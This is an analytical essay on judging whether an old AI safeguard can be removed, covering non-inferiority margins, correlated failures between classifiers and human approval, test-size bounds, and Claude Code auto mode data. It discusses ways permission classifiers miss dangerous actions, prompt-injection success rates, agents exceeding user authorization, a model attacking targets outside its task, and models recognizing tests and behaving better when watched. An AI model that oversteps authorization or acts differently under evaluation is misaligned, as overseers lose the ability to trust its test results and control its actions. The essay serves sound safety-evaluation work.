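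Non-inferiority tests have a weakness that ordinary trials do not. The FDA warns that two treatments can look alike because both work or because neither does. If the test requests are so clumsy that an unprotected model would refuse them, the chatbot will score well with or without the filter. Similarly, patients who skip their pills make two drugs look more alike, and graders who overlook harmful answers can do the same for two versions of a chatbot.

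The best check is a third group that receives no treatment, but doctors often can't withhold an effective drug from sick people. AI developers rarely have this problem, because they can run an unprotected model in a closed test environment. If that model also refuses most of the requests, the developers can't tell from the test whether the filter matters.

### The comparator decides the answer

Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode show how much depends on the third step. In March, Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, but called the same 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned the prompts off. In August, it tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts" and concluded that it was.

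The table compares the 17% with four kinds of review. The miss rates for the first two are invented. The third is based on the assumptions that a quarter of sessions have no prompts, that users catch half of the dangerous actions in the other sessions, and that dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session.

| Comparator | Dangerous actions missed | Auto mode, at 17%, is |
|---|---|---|
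| A user who reads every prompt with care | 5% | 12 points worse |
| A user who catches half | 50% | 33 points better |
| All users, including those without prompts | 62.5% | 45.5 points better |
| No prompts at all | 100% | 83 points better |

By this figure, auto mode catches 83% of dangerous actions, so it outperforms a reviewer only if the reviewer catches a smaller share. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The August statement is about a different question, so it does not contradict or replace the one from March.

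Anthropic's usage data suggest that careful reviewers are rare. The approval rate of 97% was up from 93% in March, and Anthropic attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Users' settings are better evidence than approval rates, because they show that some commands run with no review at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and many others run with fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. For nearly all of them, the rule allowed any command or was broad enough to have almost the same effect.

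These figures make a strong case for judging a safeguard as people use it, since a prompt that nobody reads prevents no harm. A developer who insisted on comparing auto mode with a perfectly attentive human would be protecting a safeguard that hardly exists, while real users kept approving everything. According to Anthropic, the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and probably nobody could make them all carefully. In its controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

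One argument for judging a safeguard as it was designed is that the developer influences how people use it. Anthropic decided how often Claude Code would prompt users. If current use is always the baseline, a company can wear its users out with prompts and then cite their exhaustion as a reason to remove the prompts. A safeguard that has stopped working is also very easy to match, since a prompt nobody reads gives almost no protection. When risks are compared, the European Medicines Agency usually expects the comparison to be with the best available treatment.

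A different form of human approval may work better than the one Claude Code had. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that people pay attention when the question is worth reading. Prompts that covered only the few riskiest actions might catch much more than the old prompts did, and Anthropic's comparison with the average user does not test that approach.

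An average also hides the users who become less safe. Suppose that nine users in ten catch 10% of dangerous actions and the tenth catches 95%. Switching all of them to a classifier that catches 83% raises the average from 18.5% to 83%, but it lowers the tenth user's rate from 95% to 83%, and that user may be the one looking after a hospital's database. Such users can return to manual approval. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand, and the scope of a safety case would state that the removal claim does not cover those changes.

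To predict whether harm will rise after the switch, a developer should compare the new system with human approval as people use it in practice, provided that it has measured that use. But a good result shows only that the new system beats a neglected safeguard. Before calling human approval unnecessary, the developer should also compare the new system with the best version of human approval it could reasonably build.

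A team should keep the comparator it chooses for all later removals. If each change may make the system up to 0.5 points worse than it was just before, four changes can make it 2 points worse even though each passed its test. Measuring each change against the original system prevents this.

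## Measuring what the old safeguard still adds

Once a team has chosen a comparator and a margin, it has to measure the old safeguard's marginal contribution. This is the harm the old safeguard would still prevent that the new method and the other remaining safeguards would not.

### Running the same cases four ways

To find the marginal contribution, a team runs the same harmful cases under four conditions.

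| Safeguards running | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| Neither | Whether the cases are dangerous at all |
| Old alone | Whether the old safeguard works as it should |
| New alone | How much harm to expect after the removal |
| Both | How much harm to expect if the old safeguard stays |

The last two rows decide the removal claim:

Marginal contribution of the old safeguard = harm with the new method alone − harm with both

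In the poison example, the filter stopped 800 requests when it ran alone. When it ran alongside the new training, it reduced harmful answers from 100 to 10, so it added only 90. A safeguard's contribution depends on what else is running, so a team has to measure it again whenever another layer changes.

If the team tests the same requests in every condition, it can set aside those that both versions handle alike and read the rest one by one to see what kind of harm the old safeguard was stopping. A model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so the team should repeat each request several times to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the safeguard.

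Comparing the new method with the old safeguard, without also testing them together, can be badly misleading about what the old safeguard still adds. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automatic checks on 560 AI agent actions that should be blocked. Some checks were fixed rules that match patterns in a command's text, and others were AI judges. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The pack added nothing to a group of three judges, because at least one judge had already caught each of the extra actions it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, but it caught two or three that all three judges had let through.

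The team also has to decide how to count cases that a safeguard refers to a person. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as misses. If the team proposes to remove human approval, there may be nobody left to receive the referrals, in which case they should count as misses.

Testing each layer separately and calculating their combined result can save money, but the calculation can be too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, checked such calculations against a working stack of seven safeguards for language models. Wherever their data were precise enough to tell, the real stack let through more attacks than predicted. It also refused 83% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with a predicted 60%. Layers affect each other when they run in sequence,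 for instance when one rewrites the prompt that the next one reads.

The comparison takes a lot of compute when the safeguard acts during training, because each condition needs its own training run, and preferably several. This may be why researchers often don't test the old safeguard and the new method together, as they mostly didn't in the experiments on replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization.

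### When two safeguards miss the same cases

The result for both safeguards depends on how far their misses overlap. For two safeguards A and B that see the same cases:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the safeguards fail independently. It is positive if they tend to fail on the same cases (correlated failure) and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the chatbot's filter and new training failed independently, 20% × 10% = 2% of requests would get past both, or 20 in 1,000. The table shows how the filter's value changes with the covariance while both miss rates stay the same.

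| Requests both miss, out of 1,000 | Covariance, in percentage points | Filter's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 60 | +4 | 40 |
| 100 | +8 | 0 |

Positive covariance makes defence in depth weaker than the separate miss rates suggest, though Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer still helps if it blocks anything the first one admits. If covariance is high, removing the filter would reduce safety less than expected, but the system was never as safe as people believed when they multiplied the miss rates together.

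Two safeguards with nothing in common in their design can still have correlated failures, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy and neither safeguard misses any of them, while each independently misses 20% of the hard ones. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all harmful requests, so their joint miss rate would be 1% if their failures were independent overall. In fact, both miss 4% of the hard requests, which is 2% of the total. A test set with a different share of hard cases would give a different covariance, so a team should test on a mixture that resembles real use and report the hard cases separately.

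Software engineers encountered correlated failure decades ago. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

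Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. All 37 cases were among the 231, so the first program could not have supplied the right answer in any of them.

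Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If they were right, the cases that a new alignment method still misses after it has passed many tests may be mostly hard ones, and an old safeguard may often miss those too. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim covered only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

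Yang found a similar pattern among checks on AI agents. Two AI judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The misses of judges from different companies did not clearly overlap less. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

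A developer who replaces a list of rules with an AI judge may therefore lose more protection than one who drops a second AI judge, even if the rules have the worse miss rate. But Yang did not prove that rules and judges fail independently, and no attacker was trying to defeat them. The rules also missed 53% of a set of cases they had not been written for.

Nobody has comparable measurements for training methods. Dung and Mai instead judged which of seven general conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. The table gives their verdicts on four of the techniques. Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and AI feedback uses another model's ratings, based on written principles. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

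| Could this make the technique fail? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the safety tax | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
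| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model generalizes from its safety training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, share all five weaknesses of human feedback. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three cheap techniques alone is risky. The other two techniques, iterated amplification and a design called Scientist AI, have fewer weaknesses in their table but would cost much more.

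The table can also help in deciding whether to remove a safeguard. Human feedback has both of representation engineering's weaknesses, so it may not add much protection where representation engineering fails. Debate shares only one of these weaknesses, and Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering together would deal with almost everything on the list.

These are tentative judgements about what could go wrong, and some are debatable. For iterated amplification, the text describes deception and collusion as possible problems, but the table marks them as not being problems. Two techniques that both have a "yes" may still fail on different occasions. A team can use the table to decide where to look for correlated failures, but it still has to run the test with both techniques.

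Even that test is of limited use when the harm is extremely rare and severe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two safeguards fail together less than once in a billion cases, a team would need about three billion cases without a joint failure.

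### How much people added to auto mode

Anthropic's study of Claude Code users contains enough data to estimate what human approval adds to auto mode's classifier. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked what the classifier would do with the same commands.

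The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people blocked 143. The classifier alone blocked 800, and people alone blocked 6. Anthropic published those four counts of blocked commands, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | People blocked it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
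| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With neither safeguard, all 1,053 commands would have gone ahead. People alone would have let through 910, the classifier alone 116, and the two together 110. Keeping human approval alongside the classifier would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. People stopped 143 commands when they were the only safeguard, but adding them to the classifier would have stopped only 6 more.

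If people and the classifier had failed independently, the joint miss rate would have been 11.0% × 86.4%, or 9.5%. The derived rate is 10.4%, so the covariance is positive, at about 0.9 percentage points. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

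Six is a small number, so the 5.2% is uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1.9% to 10.9%. People caught 13.6% of all the commands, which is outside that range, so chance probably doesn't explain the overlap if every command counts as a separate case. But Anthropic did not say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only 20, each would have appeared about 53 times, and the classifier's 116 misses might have come from just two or three of them. The interval would then be much too narrow, and the result would mainly describe how people react to those few commands.

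The interval for how much human approval adds runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, with the same reservation. A team could have removed human approval on this evidence if it had set a margin of 1.5 points in advance, but not if it had set one of 0.5 points. In either case, the team should also read the six commands, because six deleted test folders would matter much less than one deleted production database.

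The figure for both safeguards is also a calculation, because no tester reviewed commands after the classifier had screened them. It assumes that people would have made the same decisions after screening. They might instead have relaxed because they trusted the classifier, or paid more attention because they had fewer prompts to read.

### Whether people would do better in other conditions

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects because they had no code of their own to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined in March also depended on what the user had agreed to, which a real user knows and a hired tester does not. People might therefore add more protection in real use, particularly where the classifier is weakest.

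On the other hand, real users also get tired of prompts. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even if people had caught 17% of the classifier's misses, the joint miss rate would have fallen only to 9.1%, compared with 10.5% if they had caught 5%. Tiredness explains part of the poor result, but fresh testers would not have changed the conclusion much.

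Some evidence suggests that people also become less careful over months of real work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. The agents' code may have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. Reviewing finished code also differs from approving a command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions.

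Anthropic's data from real sessions again compare the old safeguard with the new one. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The data do not show how many of the harmful actions in auto mode a person would have stopped, so they do not settle what manual approval still adds.

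People might contribute more if they reviewed only doubtful cases, such as those on which a classifier's two checks disagree. In Anthropic's figures from March, the quick first check missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but the full classifier missed 17%, because the slower second check cleared some actions that the first had flagged. If a person reviewed only those actions, they would see about three-fifths of the misses, along with about 8% of the harmless actions. These are rough estimates, since they come from the test on 52 real cases. If the person caught half of the misses they saw, the miss rate would fall from 17% to about 12%, a much larger contribution than people made in the study of paid testers.

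Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 decisions. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check every action, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. This shows that asking for fewer reviews can make a system safer if people tire as Turan assumed, but Turan did not test real people.

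Experiments with people are less encouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped participants find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. Practical experience is also limited. No product surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) had adopted a system that interrupts users only for risky actions.

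Reading a prompt carefully will not help if it leaves out the information that matters. A command such as "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but what it does depends on instructions stored elsewhere in the project. If a person and a classifier see only the command, they are likely to miss the same hidden harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this kind of uninformative prompt in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed.

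Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a different check that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and then shows an AI approver what changed. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode's classifier and in 6.9% with the new check. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so these figures do not measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

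The approver in that experiment was an AI model, but an approval prompt could show people the same list of changes. They would then have information that auto mode's classifier lacks, so people and the classifier should be less likely to miss the same commands. The study of paid testers did not measure how much such a prompt would add, because its testers saw only the text of each command.

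## What a good test score can and cannot show

Suppose the chatbot team tests the new training without the old filter, and the chatbot answers none of the harmful requests. The team will probably conclude that the filter is no longer needed. How well the result supports that conclusion depends on how many requests the team sent, how varied they were, how closely they resembled real ones, and whether the model behaves the same way outside of testing.

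### How much a clean record proves

A model that fails with probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is therefore possible even when p is well above zero. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

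When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails none of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of tests a model must pass without a failure: 29 for a bound below 10%, 299 for below 1%, and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

The team can use the rule to test a removal claim without running the filter, because the filter cannot prevent more harm than occurs with the new training alone. About 600 tests with no harmful responses would put the upper bound on the rate of that harm below the margin of 0.5 percentage points (about 740 with the two-sided interval usual in non-inferiority trials). The team would still have to check that an unprotected model answers the same requests.

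A clean test result can bound a model's failure rate only if the team counts every test it runs. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 items of a test. If the team tries 20 versions of the test and reports the best result, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 64%. Fortune (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", or re-running evaluations under different conditions to get better scores. It also quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI had reported one benchmark for its GPT-6 Astra model without the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot calculate a bound on the failure rate.

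### Ten attempts at the same scenario

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well its models resist prompt injection. The testers tried each of 72 scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, ten times on each model. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

By the rule of three, 720 clean attempts give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If attempts at the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for clustered samples converts them to a smaller number of independent ones:

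effective number of attempts = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

| Correlation between attempts at one scenario | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (always the same result) | 72 | 4% |

The results cannot show which row is right, since all 720 outcomes were the same. In the same test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable automatic reviewer, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%). The attempts were strongly correlated if those successes came from five scenarios, but hardly correlated if they came from 42. Anthropic's article gives the total number of successes but not the number of scenarios they came from.

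The 4% is the safer figure to use because it depends only on whether a scenario produced any success in its ten attempts. To bring it below 1%, the testers would need 299 different scenarios. Repeating the existing 72 a thousand times each would not help. Even 4% may be too low, since scenarios can share a trick. If the 72 were all variations on ten basic tricks, the upper bound would be about 26%.

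The test provides almost no evidence about whether auto mode's classifier adds protection, because attacks rarely succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. Even if all 2,160 attempts with auto mode on were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.14%, which is higher than the rate measured with it off. The test is good evidence that these models resist attacks of this kind, since 137 of 720 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without its reviewer.

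The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test, which the testers had optimized against an older Claude model. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that soon afterwards a researcher found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

### Fifty-two real cases

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. A developer who had set a limit of 20% could not tell from this whether the classifier met it. Narrowing the interval to three points on either side would take about 600 cases, which are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it.

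More cases of the same kind would not remove two other sources of doubt. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. If harmful actions that nobody noticed are also harder for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's quick first check and to decide what information the classifier is given. A design chosen partly because it does well on a test will probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

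Anthropic also ran the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, and it missed 5.7% of them. The interval is about 4% to 7%, much narrower than the one for the 17%, but it describes artificial cases, which matter less than real ones. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", presumably because it came from agents doing real work.

### Harm too rare to test for

Some harms are so severe that a rate of one in 10,000 is far too high. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical equipment on civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

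They worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should believe about software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so software that has survived 1,000 hours has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion of the software, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that opinion. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of lasting a million, the observer must more or less believe it beforehand.

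Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to the track record of a development method. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A training method that has made eight models safe therefore has a 90% chance of making the ninth safe. Even that holds only if the ninth model resembles the others, which is doubtful when each is more capable than the last.

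Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. At about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death (a figure from the report, quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

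AI developers can test much faster than carmakers. A company could send its chatbot three million harmful requests and, if the chatbot answered none, conclude with 95% confidence that it answers at most about one in a million. But this holds only if the requests are independent. If another model wrote them as variations on 500 themes, the cautious upper bound would be 3/500, or 0.6%.

The grading would also have to be nearly perfect. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and found that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever decides if a result is a pass, then become more important. Suppose the chatbot gives some kind of dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, and there is a 1% chance that its graders cannot recognize it. That possibility alone raises the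 expected rate of dangerous answers by one in 100,000, ten times the bound that the three million tests seemed to establish. Such doubts are reasonable, given that expensive analyses claiming accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong", as Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

The limit to what testing can prove depends on the system and the evidence available, so Littlewood and Strigini did not propose a fixed one. They also did not accept that developers should stop estimating probabilities when the required ones are too small to demonstrate. In their view, a calculation that leaves people with little confidence in a system is useful because it shows them how little they know.

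Tests can show that a filter against the most dangerous requests is still needed, but a clean result cannot show that it is safe to remove. A team that wants to remove the filter needs some other reason to believe the harm cannot happen, for instance that the model never learned the dangerous information. Even with the filter in place, the system may be unsafe, because the filter and the new alignment method may miss the same requests.

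### Tests that differ from real use

A failure rate describes a system in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could use tests in one setting to predict reliability in another. Similarly, auto mode's classifier has very different miss rates on different sets of dangerous actions.

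| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11.0% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Actions taken on ambiguous instructions | 142 | 81.0% |

These tests did not all use the same version of the classifier, but the differences in their results are probably too large for that to explain all of them. The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks with ambiguous instructions. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job, and the queue also contains jobs with similar names that belong to other people. For each task, a fixed policy defined exactly which items the user had authorized the agent to change.

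The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Over a third of the 253 actions lay outside what the classifier checks. Among the actions it checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Turning auto mode on raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%, a difference of four tasks.

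Ji and colleagues warn that their 81% figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% and does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets close together, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, so both results can be right. If one in ten dangerous actions in real use were as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and the classifier missed 81% of these and 17% of the rest, it would miss 23% overall. If half were that ambiguous, it would miss 49%. A developer therefore needs to know how often users give such ambiguous instructions, which neither test measured.

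The 81% miss rate also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. One of its four kinds of task, clearing out stored files, supplied 84 of the 142 unauthorized actions, and the classifier missed 92.9% of those 84. Without that kind of task, the miss rate would have been 64%. Ji and colleagues resampled whole tasks when they calculated their interval, because one task can produce several actions. But resampling these tasks can't show how often the classifier would miss unauthorized actions in a fifth kind of task.

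The grading was less of a problem. An AI judge labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 points.

AmPermBench did not include human approval, so it does not show whether removing approval prompts makes ambiguous tasks more dangerous. Removing them may increase the danger, since users who read the prompts know which jobs are theirs. A team could check by giving people the same tasks, telling them what they own, and recording which actions they refuse.

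A perfect score can also be misleading when it comes from one narrow situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked on very difficult hacking problems and never cheated by attacking other systems planted nearby, though it could have. OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted systems and was limited evidence about other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model in a different simulated hacking challenge, where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

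If testers can sample sessions from real use, they can estimate the probability that the next session will bring a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds were seen exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the probability is about 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on this probability that adapts to results as they arrive, so that testers can decide when to stop. Neither calculation helps if the sessions come from an artificial benchmark, because it then estimates the probability of new failures on the benchmark rather than in real use.

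### Models that recognize a test

Even a realistic sample is misleading if the model knows it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

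Those models had been directed to look for tests. A model may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, it may not change its behaviour. The evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that such remarks about being tested have little effect on what reasoning models do.

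Some evaluators already limit their conclusions because models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo believed that because of this, and because it had little time, the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

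A model that mentions being tested less often is not necessarily less aware of it. When an earlier OpenAI model mentioned evaluation less often than its predecessor, Apollo cautioned that the model's awareness might only have become "less visible to evaluators", Forkast reports. Anthropic also says that its Mythos 5 model does not always put such awareness into words.

The resulting error can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the hacking challenge was a simulation. If the model attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the test would overstate the danger.

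The more worrying possibility for a removal claim is that the model behaves better when tested. A filter that looks for chemical names works the same way in tests and in real use, but trained behaviour may not. Suppose the chatbot recognizes 80% of the test requests as tests and refuses all of them, but answers 5% of the requests it takes to be real. The filter would stop 90% of the requests the chatbot would otherwise answer.

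| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered with the new training alone | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests answered with both safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Filter's marginal contribution, in percentage points | 0.9 | 4.5 |

With a margin of one point, the team would remove the filter, and harmful answers in real use would rise by 4.5 points. Testing the safeguards together does not prevent this error, because the filter has less to catch in the test than in real use. The study of paid testers partly avoided the problem for auto mode, because the vendor supplied the dangerous commands rather than waiting for the agent to misbehave. However, the classifier is also a model and could in principle respond differently in a test.

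Li and colleagues recommend that developers measure how recognizable each test is and report that alongside the safety score. Developers can also make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had GPT-6 Astra continue each one in a simulated environment. When another model tried to pick the original session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated sessions. OpenAI then compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

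A team proposing to remove the old safeguard could make the same comparison with it on and off. If the safeguard prevents more harm in the sessions the model appears to believe are real, the team should compare that larger figure with its margin. Some of those sessions may still include awareness of being tested that the model did not express.

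## Attacks designed against the new method

Someone who wants a poison recipe can study a chatbot's new training and reword the request until it works. An attack designed to defeat a particular known defence is called an adaptive attack. A fixed set of test requests contains no adaptive attacks on a new method, because people wrote those requests to get past older defences.

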